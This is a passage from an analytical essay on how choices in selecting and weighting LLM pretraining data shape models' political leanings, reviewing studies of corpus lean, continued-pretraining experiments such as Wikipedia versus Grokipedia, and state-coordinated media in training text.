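Neither filter has a rule about politics, yet DCLM's raises the share of political pages by more than half. The change in formats may matter as much. If formats shift among political pages as they do overall, a model trained on the DCLM selection will learn about politics more from forum arguments and essays and less from news reports. The "politics" label also misses some political writing. Taxes and regulation fall under finance and business in this scheme, and philosophy under literature, so FineWeb-Edu could cut much of the writing influenced by Hayek and Marx while slightly increasing the share labeled "politics".

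None of these figures shows a shift to the left or right. *AboutMe* (2024) looks somewhat more directly at the people affected, applying ten filters to websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page to see whose sites remain. Wettig and colleagues say it shows how filters amplify or suppress speech by topic, region and occupation, all of which have some connection to how people vote.

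### Mixture weights and repeated passes

A developer still has to decide how much weight to give each topic. Ettinger and colleagues used small test models to choose the weights. The mixture that did best gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does, at the expense of other subjects. This is unsurprising because they had chosen tests that prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code. They did not test for political balance.

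The choice of test alone can considerably change how much political text a training mixture contains. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Politics made up 9.6 percent of the mixture for MMLU and 5.5 percent of the mixture for HellaSwag. They conclude that data quality depends on the task a developer has in mind.

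Finally, the best-scoring pages can appear in the training data several times. In an example from the Olmo 3 paper, the bottom 40 percent of pages by quality score are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. This procedure amplifies any quirks in the quality filter. A page with "I" in every sentence may be dropped, while a similar argument in textbook prose may appear seven times.

### A thousand passages on central planning

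To see how these shares affect a model, suppose its training corpus contains 1,000 passages on whether a government can plan an economy. In 800, the writer follows Hayek and says that no ministry can gather the necessary knowledge. In the other 200, the writer follows Marx and says production should belong to the workers' state.

As with the rent-control phrase earlier, the model does best by matching the proportions in its texts, here 0.8 for a Hayekian continuation and 0.2 for a Marxist one. Its average penalty is then about 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty would be 0.69 if the model split its prediction evenly, and 0.93 if it gave the Hayekian continuation a probability of 0.99, because it would then be badly wrong on one passage in five.

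The answers users see also depend on how the program picks from these probabilities. If it draws at random, about eight answers in ten will follow Hayek. If it always takes the most likely continuation, every answer will, even though a fifth of the passages support another view.

The Marxist view has not vanished from the model. Suppose 120 of the Marxist passages open with the words "According to Marx", and so do 5 of the Hayekian ones, whose writers want to disagree with him. After that opening, the best prediction gives a Marxist continuation a probability of 96 percent (120 of 125), so a user who asks what Marx thought will get a Marxist answer.

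A model has learned a doctrine if it can state and continue it correctly when the context calls for it. It holds the doctrine, as far as a model can hold anything, if it argues that way when the question leaves the matter open. Two hundred passages may be plenty for learning Marx's ideas, while the four-to-one ratio affects which view the model holds. This is a base model, and later training can change which view it argues by default without removing what it learned.

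Suppose the developer is uncomfortable with 80 to 20 and looks for a rule that doesn't favour anyone. Say 50 people wrote the Hayekian passages and another 50 wrote the Marxist ones. The Hayekian passages average 1,000 readers and 9 citations each, and the Marxist passages average 6,000 readers and 4 citations.

| Rule | Hayek | Marx | Likeliest continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passage counts the same | 80% | 20% | Hayek |
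| Every author counts the same | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Passages count by readers | 40% | 60% | Marx |
| Passages count by citations | 90% | 10% | Hayek |

All four rules are reasonable, and someone could defend each without mentioning economics. Counting every passage once gives the most influence to whoever writes the most, even though it looks like declining to select. Counting authors equally gives an even split here only because the example has two camps of the same size. A developer who imposed a 50-50 split would have to explain why Keynesians and Christian democrats get nothing.

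Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, because nobody can collect a uniform random sample of everything people have written or said. Even a perfect sample would favour people with the schooling and leisure to write.

### The argument for calling it political

The case that selection is political can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer has to decide which texts a model learns from and how much each one counts, and taking the web as it comes is also a decision.
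2. These decisions affect which political views the model presents when a user has not asked for a particular one.
3. A decision that does this for a large number of people is political, whatever the motives of the person who makes it.

Therefore, selecting training texts is a political act.

The table above supports premise 1. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that holds for the toy model by arithmetic but needs experiments for real models. Premise 3 is about what "political" means, and by design it does not depend on intentions. We do call some decisions political because of their effects. A commission that draws electoral districts is making a political decision even if its members don't intend to help any side. Someone who thinks an act is political only if it aims to help a side will reject premise 3, and on that definition most corpus building is not political.

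### Choosing on merit

A developer might argue that texts differ in accuracy, clarity and depth, and that choosing the best ones is no more political than marking exams. Philosophers call such standards epistemic values because they concern truth and knowledge, and distinguish them from moral and political values.

One answer is that filters do not measure merit very well. Gururangan and colleagues tested one filter and found no significant difference between its scores for articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. It gave 0.93 out of 1 to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people. For essays from an English-language exam, the topic predicted the filter's scores far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays about advertising averaged 0.74, and essays about guided group travel averaged 0.05. But these are faults of one old filter,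 and a better one could avoid them.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Heather Douglas extended this argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). As Dung explains in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, she argues that choices of method and ways of describing data also make false positives or false negatives more likely, so scientists should consider which error does more harm.

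Setting the cut-off for a quality filter also requires a value judgment. Suppose a developer has 1,000 accurate and 1,000 inaccurate pages about the minimum wage. A strict cut-off lets in 50 inaccurate pages and excludes 400 accurate ones, while a loose cut-off lets in 300 inaccurate pages and excludes 100 accurate ones. Which is better depends on how bad it is for a chatbot to repeat a falsehood, compared with never having learned of a true complaint. If the excluded accurate pages are mostly by shop workers who cite no sources, the strict cut-off removes more from one side of the debate than from the other. The filter's scores can't determine whether that loss is acceptable.

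Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This is a strong reply for a physicist, but someone building a corpus has to include or exclude each page. Replacing the cut-off with a sliding scale from zero to seven repetitions doesn't help either, because someone has to set the scale.

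Dung discusses Gregor Betz's related defence that scientists can make their claims conditional on values. A developer could say, "If you care most about coding, this is the best mixture." Ettinger and colleagues come close to this when they report that emphasising question answering, mathematics or code in the tests produces different mixtures. Publishing such alternatives is useful and honest, but the developer still has to train the model on one of them.

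The merit objection still has some force. Rudner and Douglas show that values enter the decision, but the value involved may be no more political than saving money or helping students with algebra. Evidence also settles many specific points. A page that gets an election result wrong is bad by anyone's standard, and if the evidence favours Hayek on what prices do, a corpus is not partisan just because it reflects this. But a developer cannot use merit to decide how many passages should say that private ownership of capital is just.

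### Including without endorsing

Another objection is that including a text does not endorse it, just as a library does not endorse *Mein Kampf* by keeping it on its shelves. A corpus needs Marx, Hayek and writers whom almost everyone rejects so that the model can explain their ideas. Choosing texts would then be a matter of coverage rather than politics.

Including a text in a training corpus does not endorse it, just as a library does not endorse every book it holds. This is a good reason to be wary of blocklists, which can leave a model without knowledge of a subject and make it no fairer. But a text's share of the corpus can favour its view, even if nobody endorses that view. Library readers choose among separate books, so a librarian who bought four copies of Hayek for every copy of Marx would hardly change what a visitor learns from either. A model combines all its texts into a single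 set of probabilities, and in a hypothetical corpus with the same ratio, that ratio decides how the model answers an open question by default.

### If every choice is political

Critics sometimes call the selection of training texts political in a sense too broad to be informative. *Excavating AI*, an essay about the image collections used to train computer vision, calls the automated interpretation of images "an inherently social and political project". Kronlund-Drouault suggests that the ordinary bias of chatbots expresses what Marxists call the dominant ideology. If so, nothing a company does can count as less political, and the word "political" no longer distinguishes a scandal from a routine decision about punctuation.

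Dung's account of science offers a solution because it treats the influence of values as a matter of degree. Values have the most influence where there is a lot of uncertainty, where results bear directly on decisions society has to make, and where claims contain evaluative terms, as a claim about well-being does. They have more influence in toxicology than in theoretical physics, for example.

These criteria apply fairly well to training corpora. Removing the second copy of a printer manual scores low on all of them. Deciding how often a model should see editorials on rent control scores high, because nobody knows the right frequency and users will ask about rents before they vote. "Quality" is also an evaluative term. Wettig and colleagues note that it has become common to call data higher quality when training on it improves benchmark scores, so a judgement about which abilities matter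 can be mistaken for a measurement.

Selecting training texts is a political act when it means deciding how much weight to give each side of a political disagreement, because that decision can change what a model says by default and the texts' merits don't determine the right weights. Some subjects and some steps in the selection are more political than others. Making a political choice also doesn't make the developer a partisan. A company that trains its model on more Hayek than Marx may have followed a rule about citations that it would have kept even if the rule had favored Marx. If it would have changed the rule in that case, the complaint against it is much stronger.

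There is some evidence that ordinary filtering has less political effect in practice than its critics suppose. Ceron and colleagues found that pretraining collections built by different developers, with different recipes, contained very similar stances on eight areas of policy. Those developers all started from the English-language web, and that decision may have the largest political effect.

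## The political content of open training collections

The similarity between pretraining collections is one finding from a much larger count. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training texts of three publicly downloadable models: Olmo 3, Falcon2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose these models because the training texts are public and do not overlap, so a political lean that appears in all three can't come from one shared dataset.

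The researchers sampled documents at random, giving each an equal chance of selection. The largest sample, 500,000 documents, came from Dolma 3, the main pretraining collection for Olmo 3. They took 200,000 documents from each of three other collections: Dolmino 3, which is more heavily filtered and was used for the last tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining computation; RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon2; and the Pile, used to train Pythia. For post-training, they sampled the example answers used to train Olmo 3 and took a whole set of preference judgements. They excluded sections devoted to code or mathematics and documents not in English.

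Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled every document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers documents with no politics and political documents that take no clear side. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one model labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

| Collection | Documents analysed | Left | Right | Left per right |
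|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference judgements | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4 percent of pretraining documents took a political side, compared with 2.5 percent of post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and sampling error does not explain the difference. In Dolma 3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 1.73 to 1.82.

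Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of the neutral documents by topic and found casual conversation, Python code, arithmetic problems and cancer research. Only 658 were mainly about government and elections.

In Dolma 3, left-leaning and right-leaning documents share 16 of their 20 most common topics. The other four topics in left-leaning documents are gay rights and race, gender, access to housing and energy, and racism on social media. In right-leaning documents, they are Christianity, taxes in Congress, the regulation of internet providers, and markets and prices.

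The high ratios in post-training data need careful interpretation. Common topics there include stereotypes, inclusion and respectful language, and many of the texts are chatbot replies. A reply that asks a user not to stereotype an ethnic group may count as left-leaning, although its writer may have meant to encourage courtesy. Determining how such replies affect a model's stances requires separate experiments on post-training.

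### How reliable the labels are

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 American news articles from 2019 that people had already labelled. It found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. It did better on a second set, Dolma documents about policy, finding 89 percent of the right-leaning ones and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. The true ratio of left to right is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Correcting Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 for these misses gives about 1.9 with the rates from the policy documents and 2.25 with those from the news articles.

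It is not clear why the classifier misses more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. A labelling model that leans left might mistake left-leaning articles for neutral ones, but the tests can't confirm this.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the 5.4 percent figure. In the news test, the classifier gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. It must mislabel neutral web pages much less often, since only 6 percent of Dolma 3's documents got a political label, but Ceron and colleagues did not measure that rate. Even a low rate would matter because nearly all documents are neutral. If the classifier mislabelled 2 percent of the neutral documents, about a third of the "political" documents in Dolma 3 would be mistakes.

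Ceron and colleagues ran a cruder check that used no language models. They matched documents to well-known American news outlets and used human labels of each outlet's articles to decide which way it leaned. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34 percent of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning ones 0.22 percent. Of the documents matched to an outlet on either side, the left's share was 86 percent in RefinedWeb, 85 percent in Dolma 3 and 80 percent in Dolmino 3. The matched documents are a small part of each collection, but they lean in the same direction as the classifier found.

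### Stances on eight policies

Ceron and colleagues also measured support for eight kinds of policy separately. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The score for a collection is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 622 / 1,056, or about 0.59. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a stance was in favour, and −1 that every one was against.

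The table applies the formula to the published counts for two collections.

| Policy | RefinedWeb: support | RefinedWeb: oppose | RefinedWeb score | Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
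| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

Ceron and colleagues count support for the first four policies as left-wing and support for the last four as right-wing, so both collections lean left on all eight, though much more on some than on others. The documents on migration are close to evenly split, while those on the environment favour protection by almost four to one.

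The score doesn't reflect how much a collection contains on a subject. Three documents in favour and one against give 0.5, and so do 3,000 and 1,000. Labelling errors also affect it. On 200 test documents, GPT-5.4 mini's precision (the share of its labels that were right) averaged 78 percent across the policies. Some of the errors reflect real ambiguity. Two people who labelled the same documents averaged 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed most about the environment, at 0.89, and least about restrictive financial policy, at 0.48.

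The last row of the table comes closest to counting Hayek's supporters and opponents, and the opponents outnumber the supporters by almost three to one. But the opponents may include few Marxists. The score is based on opposition to deregulation, so a Christian democrat who wants stricter rules for banks counts the same as someone who wants to abolish private capital.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers 15 political topics in the web collection C4, using labels from language models playing people with different outlooks. It finds that C4 leans clearly left on gender equality, gay rights and abortion but is relatively balanced on economic topics. The economic result differs from RefinedWeb's −0.49, which may be due to the collections, the choice of topics or the labelling. Until someone applies one method to both collections, the evidence for a left lean is firmer on social issues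 than on economic ones.

RefinedWeb and the Pile have very similar scores, although RefinedWeb consists of web pages and the Pile also includes books, academic papers and many other kinds of text. Correlations between the scores of any two of the four pretraining collections range from 0.93 to 0.997. But the scores are more similar in direction than in strength. The two Olmo collections differ significantly from RefinedWeb and the Pile in support for free markets and for an open foreign policy.

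Ceron and colleagues measured finished collections, not the raw web, so the similarity does not prove that filters have little political effect. Their results can't show whether a shared lean comes from what people publish or from a bias common to the filters.

### Whether models match their texts

Ceron and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' own stances on 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that help voters find a party, in seven European countries. They tested six versions of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training texts was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most base models already showed a strong correlation, so post-training cannot be the only source of it. Pythia's correlation was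 0.66, which is not statistically significant.

These correlations are imprecise because each compares only eight pairs of scores, one for each policy. With eight pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test. A single correlation of 0.88 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left supports four of them and opposes the other four. Left-leaning models and texts tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, so any two of them will correlate strongly. Even a hypothetical model that took the left's side on all eight with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores above. The correlation of 0.88 is good evidence that models and their texts lean the same way, but weak evidence that a model matches its texts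 issue by issue. The same caution applies to the correlations between collections, although the collections' scores are themselves close.

The correlation also does not measure how strong a model's stances are. If a model's score were always a tenth of its collection's score, the correlation would still be 1.

The questionnaire and the documents also covered different foreign policy subjects. An earlier version of the paper reported that the questionnaire's statements on open foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the documents dealt with the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and American trade. A model's answers can therefore match a collection's documents on "openness" in foreign policy even when the two address different questions.

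Finally, the method counts documents without measuring their influence. A two-line comment and a 300-page report each count once, although the model makes far more predictions on the report during training. Some texts may also change a model more than others of the same length. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not show that the texts cause the stances. To show that, researchers would have to change the training texts and check whether the model's stances change.

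Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a similar comparison with 32 issues instead of eight. Each issue is a US Supreme Court case, and a survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the Court on it. For each case, the researchers searched five open collections by keyword and had Llama 3 rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They also put the survey question to eight models, 30 times each. In one case, the Court ruled that New York could not restrict religious gatherings as it had during the pandemic. The 96 documents on this case from Dolma, a predecessor of Dolma 3, had an average rating of 3.57, slightly in favor of the decision.

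Two versions of the first Olmo model, which was trained on Dolma, correlated with that collection at 0.63 and 0.57. These figures are lower than 0.88 but more informative about whether the models and the texts matched only because both leaned left. If so, the models should also have matched the Democrats in the survey, but they did not significantly match Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

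Still, Xu and colleagues found that six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training texts OpenAI has not disclosed. This fits the view that large English collections have similar politics. It also makes a correlation with Dolma poor evidence that Dolma in particular shaped a model. The evidence is limited for some cases, since the number of Dolma documents per case ranged from 57 to 2,005.

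### Skewed compared with what?

All these results describe a lean, but whether that lean is a skew depends on what counts as neutral. Ceron and colleagues call their collections skewed to the left because left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. This treats equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents as neutral, and few people would defend that on every issue.

Whether a collection looks biased, and in which direction, depends on the group it is compared with. RefinedWeb scores 0.59 on environmental protection. Suppose, for illustration, that 65 percent of voters, 75 percent of published commentators and 90 percent of environmental scientists want more protection. On the same scale, voters score 0.30, commentators 0.50 and scientists 0.80. RefinedWeb is then well to the left of voters, slightly to the left of commentators and to the right of scientists. A politician could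 use accurate figures to call the collection biased in either direction.

Voters are an attractive baseline for a product that serves the whole public, because each person counts equally. A collection that matched their views would lean liberal on some questions and conservative on others. In the survey that Xu and colleagues used, 83 percent agreed with the Court that employers may not fire people for being gay, and 85 percent agreed with its ruling against using race to assign pupils to schools. The collection would therefore favour the liberal side of the first question by about five to one and the conservative side of the second by slightly more. The developer would also have to decide which country's voters to match. Voters can also be wrong about facts, which is a reason not to adjust factual sources such as encyclopedias to match polls.

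Published writing is a more natural comparison for a program that learns by predicting text. In Ceron and colleagues' test sample of news, people had labelled 1,148 articles left-leaning and 627 right-leaning, a ratio of 1.83. Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 is not directly comparable, because it comes from a classifier that misses many left-leaning articles. Given its error rates, the classifier would have found only about 1.4 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one in the same news sample, which would put all four pretraining collections to the left of American news. Correcting with the error rates from the policy documents instead puts Dolmino 3 level with the news and Dolma 3 only a little to its left.

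The outlet check is just as sensitive. The left's share in RefinedWeb is 86 percent partly because most popular American outlets lean left by this measure. When an earlier version of the paper corrected for that, the share fell to 62 percent. Which figure is the better estimate depends on whether a fair collection should contain news in its existing proportions or give each side's outlets equal weight.

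Published writing favours people with the schooling and leisure to write, and it has other biases too. Some governments, for example, script part of their countries' news. Even a collection that reproduced the published record perfectly could pass on these biases.

Expert opinion is a reasonable baseline when a political dispute is about a fact, such as whether rent control reduces housing construction. Ready-made collections of true and false statements are little help in setting that baseline, because they contain hardly any political content. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports political content in about 2 percent of the well-known TruthfulQA collection and in less than 1 percent of the others.

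Expertise can't settle what is fair, either. A typical article on rent control mixes factual claims with claims about fairness, often in the same sentence, but the classifier gives the whole article one label.

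## What happens to a model when its training texts are changed

Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between texts and models, but this does not show which texts are responsible. A model might oppose spending cuts because many documents argue against them, but it might also have learned this from novels, forum posts and other documents that a classifier would label neutral. Only an experiment that changes the training texts can show what effect they have.

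Training many models from scratch is expensive, so most researchers use continued pretraining. They copy a finished model, train each copy on different additional text, and ask all the copies the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the additional text caused the difference.

### Early experiments

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, varied the training texts of RoBERTa and GPT-2, both tiny models by current standards. They gathered six text collections of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit forums, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They trained a copy of each model on each collection, then gave every copy the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score and an economic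 score, each from −10 to 10.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Training on left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal), but most shifts were small. News articles changed the same score by only 0.64 on average. RoBERTa also can't hold a conversation. Feng and colleagues had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose", which is very different from asking a chatbot for advice.

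They also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The political text hardly affected overall accuracy, but the versions differed in how well they handled hate speech against particular groups and false claims from particular outlets.

Kronlund-Drouault's experiments with Marxist texts are closer to the example of Hayek and Marx, but their results are hard to interpret. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists roughly indicates how closely the model associates the words. After Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist texts, the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" grew from 1,523 to 5,345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" shrank from 2,199 to 385. Both changes fit the views of Trotsky's followers, who regard Stalin's dictatorship as a betrayal of communism.

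However, Kronlund-Drouault describes the word pairs as "cherry-picked", and the paper doesn't compare the model with a copy of GPT-2 trained on an equal amount of unrelated text, so readers can't tell how far the words would have moved after training on any other text. Distances between words also don't show what the model would answer if asked why wages are low. Kronlund-Drouault used other language models, whose own leanings affect the ratings, to rate answers, and concedes that there was too little data to measure the effect of the training precisely.

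### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models in conversation. The model under test first responds to a proposition, such as that a company's only social responsibility is to make profits for its shareholders. A second model, playing a user, then argues with it for five turns. The simulated user has one of five political outlooks, from radical left to radical right. The "right" profile includes property rights, markets and scepticism about central planning, so it is fairly close to Hayek's views. The "radical left" profile includes Marx's class struggle and workers' control, while the "left" profile is nearer to social democracy.

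Left-wing users usually defend left-wing positions, and a model might agree with them only because it already favours those positions. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore had users of every outlook argue both for and against each of the 62 Political Compass propositions. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. If a model accepts the argument about workers more often than the argument about the state, it favours one side's reasons as well as its conclusions.

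Other language models sorted each reply by whether it challenged the user's position, accepted it with reservations, accepted it outright or took it further. The last two count as adoption. A reply such as "I agree that we should drop the increase, unless it exempts low earners" would not count, because it contains a reservation. The labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 100 replies.

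Before any further training, the models were more likely to adopt a position when a left-wing user defended it than when a right-wing user did. Across four models, the gap was 13.6 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For radical-right users it was 27.5 points, but this is weaker evidence of partisanship, because their profile includes authoritarian and ethnonationalist reasoning that a fair-minded judge might also find worse. When the researchers replayed 5,376 real debates from Debate.org, left-wing debaters had a 7.6-point advantage over right-wing ones.

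To see whether training text could change this, Elbouanani and colleagues took 52,304 articles about politics and politicians that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025 and fills with articles written by its Grok models. Elbouanani and colleagues cite research that found its political content and sources to the right of Wikipedia's. They used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy of each on the Wikipedia articles and another on the Grokipedia articles, in a single pass over roughly 170 million tokens.

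| Left-wing users' advantage in adoption, in percentage points | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| After Wikipedia | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| After Grokipedia | −1.2 | 0.1 |

Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that training on Grokipedia removed the left's advantage over the right, but not that it gave the right an advantage. (In the 8B model, the unadjusted rates did shift in favour of right-wing and especially radical-right users.)

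Training on Wikipedia also reduced the gap, by 5.7 points in the 32B model. That is about two-fifths of the drop after training on Grokipedia, so part of that drop may come from further training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The fairest measure of the text's effect is the difference between the effects of the two encyclopedias, which was 14.4 points for the 8B model and 8.5 for the 32B model. Both differences are far too large to be explained by the particular questions asked.

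The model already leaned left before it was trained on Grokipedia, and the new text apparently pushed it right by about the same amount, so it now adopts both sides' arguments equally often. A model that started in the middle might have ended up on the right, so this result doesn't show that Grokipedia is neutral.

Grokipedia, which an AI wrote, also differs from Wikipedia in style and choice of detail, not only in politics. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, before Grokipedia existed, and the model had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia already. The Grokipedia text might have changed the model more because it was new to it, although this would not explain why the change favoured the right.

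A gap in percentage points also depends on how often a model adopts anyone's arguments. If a model went from adopting 80 percent of the left's arguments and 40 percent of the right's to adopting 8 and 4 percent, the gap would fall from 40 points to 4, but the model would still adopt the left's arguments at twice the rate. This can't fully explain the 8B model's result, because the order of the groups changed too, but it might fully explain the 32B model's.

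### News that a government wrote

Political text published by governments is a much older and more common source than an encyclopedia by a rival AI company, and there is far more of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) use six linked studies, most of them about China, to investigate how state-coordinated media affects models. State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or curates. The researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

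First they looked for such text in CulturaX, an open training collection of web text with about 190 million Chinese documents. They searched for sequences of words that also appeared in 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Chinese central government, or in 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mention particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

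Most matching documents reuse only part of an official article. Only 12 percent came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the official wording in the training data. Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is slightly uneven because it counts official text wherever people have copied it but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

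OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training texts, so the second study tested their models indirectly. Waight and colleagues gave five commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of these phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A completion counted if changing fewer than about 40 percent of its characters would give the real ending, which is a fairly lenient standard. A model can also complete a phrase because it is predictable, but the researchers estimated that the phrases from state-coordinated media were harder to predict than the others. The phrases were probably in the models' training texts, though nobody outside the companies can say which sites they came from.

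The third study, the experiment, used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training text. The researchers trained one set of copies on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled media that matched the scripted articles in topic, date and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. The last two collections serve as comparisons because any Chinese text, or any news about the Communist Party, might make a model more favourable to the government. The researchers saved a copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each saved copy on the same English example answers so that it could respond to questions.

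They then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer from a version of Llama 2 trained on the example answers but no extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). The matched news and the ordinary web pages also raised the figure above 50 percent, but by less.

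The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, whether the change was a small improvement in tone or a complete reversal. Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The model trained on matched news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

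The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked in English. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and to a lesser extent to Korean. A model can therefore have different political leanings in different languages, and a test in English may miss what a Chinese-speaking user sees.

Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the example answers into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. Ordinary example answers can apparently undo part of what a model has learned from slanted text, at least when both are in the same language.

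### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 matching questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The research assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

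With language models as judges, the figure for China was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o. It was 68.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The researchers found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

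The gap between the two languages may instead exist because people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do, whether or not a government scripts their news. Censorship also removes criticism before any crawler can collect it. The gap alone doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes.

The sixth study helps somewhat by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language. The advantage of the local language was larger in countries with less press freedom, as measured by Reporters Without Borders. In the freest countries, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern also appeared when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison. National pride alone would not explain this pattern, because it should lead models to praise Finland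 in Finnish about as much as they praise Uzbekistan in Uzbek.

This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages. The influence may also not be limited to state media. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies shape models' answers, particularly through languages spoken mainly in one country. An institution may have this effect without intending it if it publishes a lot of consistent text in a language with little other text.

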